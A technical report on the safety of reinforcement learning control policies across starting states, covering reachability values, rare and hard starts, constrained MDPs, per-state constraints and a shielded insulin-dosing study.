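# Safety of reinforcement learning policies across starting states: rare and hard cases, and losses on easy ones

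## Starting states, safe sets and the training distribution

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total of a numerical reward. Engineers use the method for legged robots, cars, drones and aircraft, where writing a good control rule by hand is difficult. Good average performance is often not enough for these machines. A car should avoid a collision from every situation where one is avoidable, including those that came up once in ten thousand training runs.

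The *policy* is the learned control rule, a function from what the system observes to an action, and is now usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run from beginning to end, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards counting for less. The *starting state* is the state in which an episode begins. The *starting condition* is the starting state together with any other quantities that stay fixed for the whole episode, such as the friction of the road or the position of an obstacle. During training, the starting condition of each episode is drawn at random from the *training distribution*, which someone has to choose. A common choice, called domain randomisation, is a uniform distribution over a range of plausible values. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) gives the standard objective as finding the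 policy with the highest expected return over starting states drawn from the chosen distribution.

Defining safety also requires a *failure set*, the set of states that the system must never enter. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), a racing car's failure set contains the states in which the car is off the track or in contact with another vehicle. The paper treats this set as part of the car's operational design domain, the agreed conditions under which the machine must operate safely.

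### A car closing on another

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a car approaching another from behind. The initial closing speed and the strongest braking that the weather allows vary from episode to episode. The failure set contains every state in which the gap has closed.

Put round numbers on it. The gap is 40 m, the car closes on the one ahead at relative speed v, its strongest braking is a, and the car ahead holds its speed. Full braking removes the closing speed in v/a seconds. Over that time the average closing speed is v/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2a). A crash is avoidable only if

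v²/(2a) ≤ 40.

At 20 m/s on a dry road, with a = 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop and has 15 m to spare. On ice, with a = 4 m/s², it needs 50 m, which is more than the 40 m available, so no policy can prevent the crash. A starting condition is *feasible* if at least one policy avoids failure from it, so the dry start is feasible and the icy one is not.

The dry figure is realistic. Tests in *Consumer Braking Information* found average peak friction coefficients of 0.89 to 0.95 on dry asphalt, which correspond to a deceleration of roughly 9 m/s². The figure for ice is generous. *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) gives 0.10 as the customary coefficient for a locked wheel on ice, although its measurements varied a great deal. At that coefficient, a car decelerates at about 1 m/s² and needs 200 m to stop from a closing speed of 20 m/s. The formula also assumes instant braking. At this speed,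 the car travels another 10 m if braking is delayed by half a second and 20 m if it is delayed by a full second. From the dry start, the car can still stop in time after the half-second delay, but not after the full second.

Suppose a policy brakes late because nearly all its training episodes took place on dry roads and the return gave some credit for keeping up speed. It brakes fully whenever the gap is at or below the dry stopping distance plus 2 m, and not before. The table compares the highest closing speed that is feasible from 40 m with the highest at which this policy avoids a crash.

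| Strongest braking (m/s²) | Highest feasible closing speed (m/s) | Highest speed the late-braking policy handles (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 2.1 |

On the dry road, no policy could do better. On a slightly slippery road, with a = 6, the policy fails from more than half of the feasible range of speeds. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, for example, the car needs 33 m to stop and has 40 m, but the policy doesn't start braking until the gap is 27 m, and the car hits the one ahead at about 9 m/s.

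This example has three nested sets. The largest contains all the starting conditions of interest, meaning every combination of speed and road that the designers care about. Within it is the feasible set, and within that is the *safe set* of the particular policy, the starting conditions from which that policy avoids failure. Training cannot make the infeasible starts safe; that would require better brakes or a longer gap. For starts that are feasible but outside the policy's safe set, a better policy exists, but training has not found it. The rest of this report is about those starts.

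Two kinds of feasible start are likely to fall into it. A start is *rare* if the training distribution gives it a low probability, as with slippery roads in the example. It is *hard* if only a precise or long sequence of actions avoids failure, or if some stated baseline policy cannot solve it. A closing speed of 25 m/s on the dry road is hard in the first sense, because the car needs just over 39 m to stop and has 40 m, so braking 0.04 s late causes a crash. A start is *easy* if the baseline solves it reliably. Rarity and difficulty often go together, but a slow approach on a slippery road may be rare and still easy.

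UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and makes a distinction similar to the one between feasible and infeasible starts. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that two models accompany the regulation to separate preventable traffic scenarios from the rest, and that the automated system must avoid an accident in the preventable ones. Because these are models of a driver, the scenarios they classify as preventable may not be exactly those in which the best possible policy could physically avoid an accident.

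### The reachability value

Checking whether a state is in the failure set is not enough, because a crash can already be unavoidable in a state outside it. In the icy start at 20 m/s, the cars are still 40 m apart, but they are certain to crash. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that drives towards a wall. On a plot of position against velocity, a parabola separates the states where the robot can still avoid the wall from those where it cannot. This parabola is the curve that the robot traces under maximal braking. In every state on the wrong side of it, the robot has not yet hit the wall but inevitably will.

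Full braking is obviously the best response in these examples, and so a formula settles which starts are feasible. For a walking robot nobody knows the best response in advance. A general definition therefore has to range over policies. Take a function h of the state that is positive inside the failure set and zero or negative everywhere else; for the car, minus the gap in metres will do. The *reachability value* of a state s is then

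V(s) = min over policies π of [ max over times t ≥ 0 of h(s_t) ],

where s_t is the state that the policy π has brought about at time t after starting from s. The inner maximum finds the worst moment of the whole run. The outer minimum picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad.

The feasible set is exactly the set of states where V(s) ≤ 0. From each of these states, some policy keeps h at or below zero at every moment and so never enters the failure set. From an infeasible state, where V(s) > 0, h becomes positive at some moment under every policy. In the car example, V is v²/(2a) − 40, provided the simulated cars can pass through each other and the overlap counts as a negative gap. V is −15 for the dry start and +10 for the icy one, so it also gives the margin in metres.

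Without the minimum over policies, the same expression gives V^π(s), the value at the worst moment under one fixed policy π. The minimum over all policies cannot be larger than the value for any one of them, so V(s) ≤ V^π(s), and a policy's safe set always lies inside the feasible set. For the late-braking policy at 20 m/s and a = 6, V^π is +6.3, which means this policy crashes, while V is −6.7, which means another policy could have avoided the crash. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) states the same inclusion for systems that also face an adversary.

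Road friction is not a state in the ordinary sense, since no action changes it, but So and colleagues add such parameters to the state as extra coordinates that stay constant through the episode. One function V then covers both starting states and starting conditions, though each parameter adds a dimension to the state.

Papers differ in their terms and sign conventions. *Feasible set*, *maximal safe set* and *viability kernel* all refer to the largest set of states that some policy can keep safe; *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses "viability kernel". Other papers, such as *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023), use "safe set" to mean only the states that are free of failure at the present moment. Several papers also flip the sign, so that negative values mean failure.

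If the car ahead may brake at any time, the definition of a feasible start has to include that car's behaviour. The usual way is to assume the worst and count a start as feasible only if the policy can avoid failure against every allowed disturbance. This shrinks the feasible set, sometimes by a lot. Random dynamics complicate the definition further, because the same policy can crash from a given start on one run and not on the next. The 2023 paper therefore replaces yes-or-no membership in the feasible set with the probability of ever entering the failure set. It argues that in many environments even the best policy carries some risk from a large part of the state space, so requiring zero risk would leave very few feasible states.

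### Why grids give way to learning

For small systems a computer can calculate V directly. The classical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, lays a grid over the state space and works backwards from failure. In its simplest form, with time in discrete steps, it starts by setting V equal to h at every grid point. It then updates each point by the rule

new V(s) = max( h(s), min over actions of the old V at the next state ).

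After k passes, V is positive at the states from which failure is unavoidable within k steps, whatever actions are taken. This region grows outwards from the failure set until further passes add no states, and the remaining states form the feasible set. The computation also gives a policy, which takes the action that attains the minimum in each state.

The result is as close to a guarantee as this field offers, but it depends on the accuracy of the model and the fineness of the grid. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) says the approach finds the approximate maximal safe set, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. With 51 points along each dimension, a grid has about 133,000 points in three dimensions, 6.8 million in four and 18 billion in six. The simulated one-legged robot in the experiments of So and colleagues has a 14-dimensional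 state, which would take about 8 × 10²³ points, and their simulated pair of aircraft has a 36-dimensional state.

Faster hardware makes online safety checks practical for small models of vehicles, but computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a grid solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to recompute the whole set while the robot is moving. On one workstation card, it solves a standard three-dimensional pursuit problem with 51 points per dimension in 9 milliseconds. A four-dimensional pursuit problem takes 222 milliseconds at the same resolution, about 25 times as long, and 16 milliseconds at 31 points per dimension. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that their solver doesn't remove the exponential growth: "we only move the constants." At six dimensions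 and 51 points per dimension, a single copy of V in 32-bit numbers would fill about 70 gigabytes, more than the card's 20 gigabytes.

The survey by Ganai and colleagues puts the practical limit of grid methods at six dimensions, while learned versions have reached 112, most of them lidar readings. Learned methods scale further because they sample only states from episodes the policy runs, and a neural network generalises from these to the rest of the space.

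Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can't learn V directly, because they add rewards up over time, whereas V depends on the single worst moment. One solution is to change the algorithm. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) derive an update rule without a sum, prove that repeated updates converge to a discounted value with the same sign as the undiscounted one, and interpret reinforcement learning as a way of approximating that value from samples. Another solution, used by So and colleagues, is to keep the standard algorithm and change the reward. The policy gets a reward of −1 on entering the failure set, which ends the episode, and 0 at all other times. The return is then 0 for a safe episode and −1 for a failed one, and the best achievable return is 0 exactly where V(s) ≤ 0.

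Unlike the grid, neither route treats all states equally. In the second, the average return over training episodes is minus the fraction that end in failure, so a rare start hardly affects it. Learning also leaves the feasible set unknown. With deterministic dynamics, one safe run proves that its start is feasible, at least for the length of the run, which is 1,000 time steps in most of these experiments. After a crash, it is unclear whether the start was infeasible or the policy was bad. For this reason, So and colleagues count a start as feasible if any method they tried kept it safe on any training run. This convention is sensible, but it misses feasible starts on which every method failed, so it probably makes all the methods look somewhat safer than they are.

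For any policy trained in this way, we need to know whether its safe set extends to the feasible starts that are rare or hard and, if it has been retrained to be safer, whether it lost safety on starts that used to be easy. A single safety figure isn't enough to answer either question. Suppose one policy is safe from 90 of 100 feasible starts and its retrained successor from 92. The successor may have gained two starts and lost none, or gained nine and lost seven. In the second case, a car using the successor would be more dangerous for a driver who only ever encounters those seven starts.

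## Why a policy that is safe on average can fail from particular starting states

Averaging over starting states does not necessarily make a policy less safe. Suppose the policy observes the whole starting condition and only failure lowers the return. Then crashing from one start never improves the return from another, so a single policy can be safe from every feasible start. A training run that reached the highest possible average return would produce a policy that is safe from almost all of them. An explanation that blames averaging therefore has to show where this argument fails.

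### One policy can be safe from every feasible start

Assume deterministic dynamics and a finite number of actions, and take the reachability value V from the previous section. Once its update rule has converged, V(s) is the larger of h(s) and the lowest V that a single action can reach. If V(s) ≤ 0, neither is positive, so s lies outside the failure set and at least one action leads to a next state that is also feasible. Let the policy π* take such an action in every feasible state. From a feasible start, it stays in feasible states and never enters the failure set. Its choice depends only on the current state, which includes friction and similar quantities, so the same π* works from all feasible starts. So et al. prove a version of this result for their own setting.

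The training distribution draws an infeasible start with some probability F. Every policy fails from those starts, so no policy has an average failure rate below F, and π* has a rate of exactly F. Any other policy's rate is F plus the total probability of the feasible starts from which it fails, so it matches π* only if that total is zero. If there are finitely many possible starts and each has positive probability, a policy that matches π* is safe from every feasible one. If friction can take any value in a range, such a policy may still fail at isolated values that training has zero probability of drawing, which is the reason for the qualifier "almost all".

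A similar problem arises with rewards in general. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) distinguishes an optimal policy, which is best for one starting distribution, from a uniformly optimal policy, which is best for every starting distribution. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, an optimal policy is also uniformly optimal if the starting distribution gives every state some probability. Without that condition, an optimal policy need not take good actions in states it never visits.

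Optimizing a policy's average safety does not sacrifice safety from particular starting states if training reaches the exact optimum, the policy can be any function of the state, it observes everything relevant, and the objective penalizes only failure. In practice, all four assumptions are doubtful.

### Almost optimal is not enough

Training stops short of the optimum. Grand-Clément calls a policy ε-optimal if its expected return is within ε of the best possible. When the return is −1 for a failed episode and 0 for a safe one, the shortfall from the best possible return is the probability of drawing a feasible start from which the policy fails. An ε-optimal policy can therefore fail from any set of feasible starts with total probability ε, and all such sets give the same expected return. Safety from a feasible start with probability p is guaranteed only if the shortfall is smaller than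 p. With a million equally likely starts, the expected return must be less than one millionth below the optimum.

So and colleagues built a small task, ToyLevels, in which this matters. An agent appears at the top of a map and falls at a constant rate. At each step it can shift left, shift right or do neither, and it has to reach the bottom without touching an obstacle. Its horizontal position at the top is the starting condition. The starting distribution has three parts:

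| Region | Probability | What the agent faces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | Plenty of room, so even clumsy control usually succeeds |
| Hard | 0.01% | A narrow passage with a zone that pushes the agent to the right |
| Impossible | 9.99% | An obstacle that no sequence of shifts can avoid |

From a hard start, the agent must get to the left of the pushing zone and then shift left at every step. Suppose a policy never learns to do this and fails from every hard start, but stays safe from every easy one. Both its failure rate and its safety rate would still be close to the best possible. Its failure rate would be 10.00%, when the lowest possible is 9.99%. Its safety rate, the share of feasible starts from which it stays safe, would be 90/90.01, or 99.989%.

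Training provides just as little signal about hard starts. In the settings for this task, 1,024 simulated agents each take 30 steps between updates, and training lasts for 5,000 updates. That is about 154 million steps, or about 770,000 episodes if each runs to the maximum of 199 steps. If their starting states were drawn from the distribution above, about 77 of those episodes would have hard starts, or about one every 65 updates.

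Monitoring the average return would not reveal the problem either. Solving the hard region instead of ignoring it changes the average by only 0.0001. At a failure rate near 10%, the outcome of one episode has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it takes 9 million episodes to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.0001. Nearly all of that noise comes from the impossible starts, where no policy can change the outcome.

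### Why hard starts are slow to learn

A starting state can stay unsafe even if it isn't rare. In an example from So and colleagues, a policy moves through a chain of states. In each state before the last, it chooses between moving to the next state and ending the episode with a return of −1. If it reaches the last state, the episode ends with a return of 0. A chain of ten states therefore requires nine correct actions in a row. A policy that chooses correctly half the time reaches the end in 0.5⁹ of its episodes, or about 0.2%.

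To improve the policy, the learning algorithm must estimate the gradient, which is the rate at which the average return rises as the policy becomes more likely to act correctly. The simplest method, REINFORCE, computes an estimate from each episode by making each action the policy took more or less likely according to the return that followed. Suppose a single parameter q, currently 0.5, sets the probability of the correct action in every state of the chain, and returns are not discounted. The wrong action that ended the episode was followed by a return of −1, so it contributes +2 to the estimate, which pushes q up. Every correct action before it was followed by the same return, so each contributes −2.

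So an episode that goes wrong at the first step gives an estimate of +2, which has the right sign. One that goes wrong at the second gives 0. An episode with eight correct actions and a mistake at the ninth gives −14, which strongly pushes the policy towards acting correctly *less* often. A successful episode gives 0 because its return is 0. The estimates average out to the right answer, but only over many episodes, and their variance grows with the length of the chain because longer chains allow larger errors in the wrong direction.

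The chance of success in a chain of H states is q^(H−1), so the true gradient, which serves as a check, is (H−1)q^(H−2). The last column of the table is the variance divided by the square of the gradient. This is the number of episodes needed for the standard error of the estimate to fall to the size of the gradient.

| States in the chain | Chance of success | True gradient | Variance of one estimate | Episodes needed |
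|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0.5 | 3.25 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.035 | 7.35 | about 5,900 |

Most of the difficulty in the bottom row comes from the shrinking gradient. In this example, the gradient keeps shrinking towards zero as the chain gets longer, while the variance levels off below 8. So and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the variance, which does contribute because noisier estimates force the algorithm to take smaller steps.

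Their remedy is to draw starting states in proportion to variance. Suppose 8,350 episodes are divided between a chain of two states and a chain of ten, each with its own q. An even split gives each chain 4,175 episodes, and the averaged estimates have variances of 0.00024 for the short chain and 0.00176 for the long one. A split in proportion to variance gives the short chain 1,000 episodes and the long chain 7,350, and both variances become 0.001. Learning on the long chain now uses a less noisy signal, at the expense of precision that the short chain did not need.

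The improvement is modest. The standard error for the long chain falls from 0.042 to 0.032, against a gradient of 0.035, so the estimate is still barely usable. Even with only a quarter of its original episodes, the short chain has a gradient about 32 times its standard error. Practical algorithms such as PPO, which So and colleagues use in their experiments, also subtract a learned estimate of the expected return, which removes some of the noise. The chain example helps explain why a uniform starting distribution doesn't produce uniform progress, but it can't be used to predict how many episodes a real robot needs.

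### Shared weights and hidden parameters

In the example with two chains, each chain has its own q, so learning one cannot affect the other. A neural network uses the same weights for all starts, so an update that helps with one start can change the behaviour from another. A network also tends to give similar actions for similar observations, whereas the policy π* in the proof could be any function of the state.

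When two groups of starts pull the network's weights in opposite directions, the average objective counts each group's pull in proportion to its probability. In ToyLevels, the easy starts count 9,000 times as much as the hard ones, so the hard starts would have to pull 9,000 times as strongly to balance them. Some conflict of this kind is likely because, as So and colleagues note, the hard region needs slightly different behaviour from the rest. A bigger network may be able to represent both behaviours, but training won't necessarily find them, because once the easy starts are solved, the only remaining reason to change the weights comes from episodes that hardly ever occur.

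Hidden parameters are a more basic obstacle, because they can make even an exactly optimal policy fail from some starts. For example, a robot may be moving fast along a corridor towards a wall, with an opening on the left in 90% of episodes and on the right in the other 10%. The robot can't see which side the opening is on until it is too late to turn. Each start is feasible, since turning towards the opening avoids the wall, but no single policy is safe from both. The policy with the best average always turns left, so it crashes from every start with the opening on the right.

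A hidden parameter causes this trouble when two conditions look the same, need different actions, and leave no time to tell them apart. In the braking example of the previous section, hidden friction does no harm if the only goal is to avoid a crash, because braking fully and at once is the best response on every road. A policy with memory can sometimes identify the parameter in time, for instance by braking lightly and measuring how the car responds.

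### When a limit on expected cost allows compensation

The last assumption was that only failure matters. Most machines also have a job to do, and a car that never moves is safe but useless. The usual way to combine the two aims is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a second signal, the cost, which is often 1 for each unsafe time step and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most some limit d. Both expectations are averages over the starting distribution.

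Here the exact optimum can be unsafe from particular starts, even if the policy observes everything and every start has positive probability. Consider a delivery robot that incurs a cost of 1 for each time step in which it touches an obstacle, with a limit of 0.1 per episode. From 99% of starts its expected cost is 0.05. The other 1% begin in front of a cluttered doorway, where the robot can either creep through at an expected cost of 0.05 or push through at an expected cost of 5. Pushing through earns 10 more units of return. If it pushes, its average cost is

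0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.0995,

which is within the limit. Pushing through also raises the average return by 0.1, so the optimal policy does it every time. Its expected cost from the doorway is fifty times the limit, and the low cost from all the other starts pays for it. More training won't help, as the policy is already the correct solution to the problem that the designers posed.

The action a policy should take in one state can therefore depend on how often episodes begin in another. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states, Left and Right, and a constraint that the expected total of a second signal, called utility, must not be negative. In Left, the policy can stay, with reward 0 and utility 0, or move to Right, with reward 1 and utility −1. In Right, it stays forever and receives reward 1 and utility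 1 at every step.

Suppose each step counts for a quarter as much as the one before. Starting in Right then has a utility of 4/3, and moving there from Left has a utility of −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. If all episodes start in Left, the policy has to stay put. If half of them start in Right, the average utility of moving is +1/3, and the best policy moves at once, even though moving from Left still has a utility of −2/3.

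In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tercan and Ozay (2025) conclude that, in general, no single policy for a constrained problem is optimal for all starting distributions, so the problem must be solved again when the distribution changes. The policy could instead depend on where the episode began, but that requires a separate optimisation for each start, which is infeasible in a large state space. With less computation, Tercan and Ozay use the solution for one distribution to bound the best return that any policy could achieve under another. An engineer can use this bound to decide whether solving the problem again is worth the effort.

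The same compensation can occur within an episode. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an example that Haviv published in 1996, in which the optimal constrained policy from one starting state is no longer optimal at a state it reaches later. This cannot happen in an unconstrained problem. Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the constraint at the later states.

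Because costs are never negative, an average-cost limit of zero rules out a positive cost from any start that training can draw. But no policy can meet that limit if the distribution contains impossible starts. In ToyLevels, where each failed episode has a cost of 1, the average cost cannot fall below 0.0999. Designers who don't know this figure might choose a limit of 0.1, which looks strict, but the extra 0.0001 is exactly enough to let a policy fail from every hard start. Ganai and colleagues (2023) make the related complaint that the limit needs a lot of tuning and usually ends up above zero, which makes little sense for requirements such as collision avoidance.

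### A separate constraint for each start

The direct way to prevent compensation is to apply the limit to each start separately. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) requires the expected cost from every feasible start to be at most d. In the doorway example, this rules out pushing through, because its cost of 5 exceeds the limit of 0.1 regardless of the costs from other starts.

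The method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for constrained problems, to weight cost against return. An ordinary constrained algorithm uses one weight λ for all starting states. It maximises return minus λ × (expected cost − d), where d is the cost limit, raising λ while the average cost is above d and lowering it while the average is below. Feasible Actor-Critic uses a second neural network to compute a separate weight λ(s) for each state. This weight rises whenever the predicted cost from that state exceeds the limit, so low costs from other states can't offset it.

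At the optimal solution, the Lagrange multiplier for a state is zero if the policy meets the safety limit there with room to spare, and can be positive if the policy only just meets it. If no policy can meet the limit from a state, the multiplier keeps rising as training continues, so a very high value suggests that the state is infeasible. Researchers have to choose what counts as very high. Ma and colleagues used a threshold of 2 in their navigation experiments, which they derived from the relative sizes of the gradients.

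Ma and colleagues first demonstrate the problem with a braking task. A car that can decelerate at up to 5 m/s² approaches a stationary obstacle, and the reward penalises hard braking. They trained a policy with an ordinary expected-cost constraint, using only feasible starts drawn from a uniform distribution, then tested it on a grid of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. The set of starts from which it avoided the obstacle poorly matched the true feasible region. Rare or impossible starts can't explain this result, but it could be due to imperfect training or to low costs from some starts compensating for high costs from others.

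The main experiments used simulated robots that collect rewards among obstacles, with a limit of 10% on the share of dangerous actions. In one task, Car-Goal, a standard algorithm called PPO-Lagrangian kept the average share at 9.8%, but 47 of 100 test episodes exceeded the limit, compared with 8 for Feasible Actor-Critic. In the other task, Point-Button, 3 episodes exceeded the limit with Feasible Actor-Critic, compared with between 52 and 73 for the three algorithms that constrain expected cost. Ma and colleagues also plotted the predicted cost for a batch of states under one of these three algorithms. The distribution was roughly symmetrical around the limit, so about half of the states were above it.

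This shows that an average can meet a limit while many individual episodes break it. It is weaker evidence about particular starting states, because one bad episode doesn't prove that the expected cost from that state is too high. Feasible Actor-Critic was also safer on average, with 6.1% dangerous actions in Car-Goal, and any algorithm whose average is further below the limit will have fewer episodes above it. A fairer test would have given PPO-Lagrangian a stricter limit.

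The safer method had a lower return in Car-Goal, 7.5 against 11.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. Some loss is to be expected, because if all starts are feasible, every policy that meets the limit from each start also meets it on average, so the separate constraints can only shrink the choice of policies. However, Ma and colleagues present a theorem that, under strong assumptions about convexity, the return under separate constraints is at least as high. Together, the two results would imply equal returns, but the returns in the experiments differed.

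In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) independently tested Feasible Actor-Critic on simulated driving. In dense traffic, its average safety cost was 3.3 per episode, against 9.2 for a comparable algorithm with a single multiplier, but it reached the destination less often (68% of episodes against 74%). In a simpler task with a speed limit, the two algorithms had about the same cost. The network that sets the multipliers was also unstable, and performance could drop sharply when the network learned too fast.

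Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing all the penalty weights with one fixed penalty on max(0, expected cost − d), computed separately for each state. A state whose expected cost is below the limit d adds zero to this penalty, so it can't offset a state above the limit. In the traffic task, this simpler method had a cost of 4.3 and a success rate of 73%, which looks like the better trade-off.

Giving each starting state its own constraint prevents safety from some starts from offsetting danger from others, but rare starts remain a problem. The algorithm can't list all the feasible starts, so it samples them, which effectively weights each constraint by the probability of its start. Ma and colleagues prove that this leaves the ideal solution unchanged, because a constraint's multiplier, which sets the strength of its penalty, can rise to make up for a small weight. But the network has to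 learn the multipliers, and it gets very few chances to correct the one for a start that comes up once in ten thousand episodes.

### Treating infeasible starts separately

Feasible Actor-Critic allows each start a certain expected cost. Methods based on the reachability value are stricter and allow no failure from a feasible start. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses two objectives. From feasible starts, the policy maximises return subject to V^π(s) ≤ 0, so even the worst moment of the run must be safe. From infeasible starts, where no policy can meet this constraint, it makes the worst moment as mild as possible. The designers then don't have to loosen the limit on feasible starts to accommodate infeasible ones.

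The formulation dates from 2022, and Ganai and colleagues raised two objections to it. From an infeasible start, the policy is penalised only for its worst violation, so it can keep committing smaller ones without limit. It is also not guaranteed to return to safety where that is possible. Their version instead minimises the discounted sum of violations. When the dynamics are random, it also blends the two objectives according to the probability that even the safest policy would fail.

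Li and colleagues compared their method with several others on two simulated robots with a speed limit, training each method five times. On one robot, HalfCheetah, an algorithm that constrains expected cost averaged 28.3 violations per episode, slightly over its budget of 25. Safe Score Matching averaged 0.0, with a slightly higher return. But another method based on reachability had the worst result on this robot, averaging 392 violations. It broke the limit at almost every step in two of its five training runs, so using the right constraint evidently does not guarantee that training will satisfy it.

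Another difficulty is that the method relies on a learned estimate of V to determine which starts are feasible. Li and colleagues show that if the estimate's error never exceeds some bound, the only infeasible states that can be misclassified as feasible are those whose true value lies between zero and that bound. They also say that such a bound is hard to establish in practice. The estimate is learned from the same training episodes as the policy, so it is likely to be least reliable for starts that those episodes rarely include.

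### Rare, hard, unfamiliar and impossible starts

A policy can be unsafe from a particular starting state for several reasons, which need different remedies. Some states are rare but easy to handle. For example, a car approaching slowly on an icy road only needs to brake early, but if just one training episode in ten thousand starts this way, the policy may never learn to brake early enough. Sampling such starts more often should fix this.

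More samples help less when the starting state is hard. The chain of ten states stays difficult even when half of all episodes begin there, because nearly every attempt fails and the algorithm learns little from the failures. It may need a better way to find the correct sequence of actions, or easier starting states that lead up to the hard one.

Starting states can also be both rare and hard without anyone intending it. In a driving task by So and colleagues, a car shares a circular two-lane track with two others, whose speeds are drawn from a uniform distribution. For a tiny part of the range of speeds, the only safe course is to overtake through a narrow gap. The seemingly neutral choice of a uniform distribution makes this manoeuvre extremely rare.

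An *unfamiliar* start lies outside the training distribution. Suppose a car trained on roads where it can brake at 4 to 8 m/s² meets one that allows only 2 m/s². Stopping may be feasible, and even easy for a policy trained on roads like this one. But the training average gave this start no weight, so even a policy that is exactly optimal on average is not guaranteed to stop. Whether the car stops depends on how the network generalizes from the roads it was trained on.

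Training from an impossible start, such as a position directly above the obstacle in ToyLevels, is wasted. But the learning algorithm can't simply skip these starts, because a crash alone doesn't distinguish them from hard ones. In ToyLevels, a policy that has mastered the easy region still fails from 10% of starts, and 99.9% of those starts are impossible. An algorithm that practises whatever it fails at would spend nearly all its effort on them. One that trains against the worst start could settle on an impossible one, where all policies score the same.

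## How trained policies perform from unfamiliar starting states

Only experiments can show what a policy does from unfamiliar starting states, meaning states outside its training distribution. To show that a policy generalises badly, an experiment has to compare the policy's results from unfamiliar states with those from familiar ones. It also needs evidence that the unfamiliar states are feasible, because a failure that no policy could avoid is not a failure to generalise.

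### Insulin doses for unseen patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to manage simulated diabetes. Every five simulated minutes, the policy recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrate to keep the patient's blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). It observes 14 quantities, including a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal. It doesn't observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how fast the patient absorbs it. These traits stay fixed for the whole episode, so each patient is a separate starting condition with hidden parameters.

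The simulator has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. It models Type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, Type 2 with a pump and Type 2 without one. For each of the nine combinations of age group and treatment, Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight algorithms that limit expected cost. All training for a combination used one patient, and the seven-day tests used the other nine in that age group.

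Kwon and colleagues give two clinical targets: glucose in range more than 80% of the time, and a risk index, which rises as glucose approaches dangerous levels, below 5. On the training patient, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average, with glucose in range 83–89% of the time. On unseen patients, all seven missed both, as time in range fell to 74–78% and the risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. Time in range typically fell by ten percentage points, or 2.4 hours a day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range only 37% of the time on the training patient and did about as badly on the others.

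These are averages over patients, so they don't show how many patients a given policy endangered. Training on one patient is also an extreme case, which Kwon and colleagues chose because data on individual patients are scarce in practice. Such training includes no examples of how patients' bodies differ, so a policy trained on a varied group might lose much less.

### Filtering the doses

Kwon and colleagues then placed a filter, which they call a shield, between the policy and the patient. A separate neural network predicts how glucose will change after each of the policy's preferred doses, combined with each possible meal size. If the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield sharply lowers the probability of that action without changing the policy. The prediction network adapts to the patient by mixing several basic glucose curves, with weights it fits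 to the patient's recent readings.

The table gives the average time in range, without and with the shield, for two of the stronger algorithms.

| Treatment | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 77.5% → 85.6% | 80.8% → 85.5% |
| Type 2, pump | 78.8% → 93.0% | 81.5% → 95.1% |
| Type 2, no pump | 77.3% → 81.8% | 74.9% → 80.0% |

The paper's headline gains of 13 to 14 percentage points occurred only in Type 2 diabetes with a pump. In the other two treatments, these algorithms gained between 4 and 8 points. The unshielded averages here are 2 to 3 points higher than in the first comparison, so the two sets of runs can't be identical, but the difference is small compared with most of the gains. Of the 21 combinations of algorithm and treatment that exclude PCPO, 2 met both clinical targets without the shield and 14 met them with it.

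In each treatment, at least one shielded policy kept glucose in range more than 85% of the time on average, so an 80% target was achievable for the unseen patients as a group. The unshielded policies missed it for some reason other than the patients' difficulty.

A simpler filter, modelled on the fixed rules in commercial insulin pumps, often made glucose control worse. Its large corrections for high glucose pushed glucose too low, which triggered rescue meals that raised it again. The predictive shield caused a milder version of this problem in patients without a pump. Their glucose became more variable under three of the eight algorithms, even though time in range improved. The shield also did little to improve PCPO, because it can only choose among actions that the policy already ranks highly.

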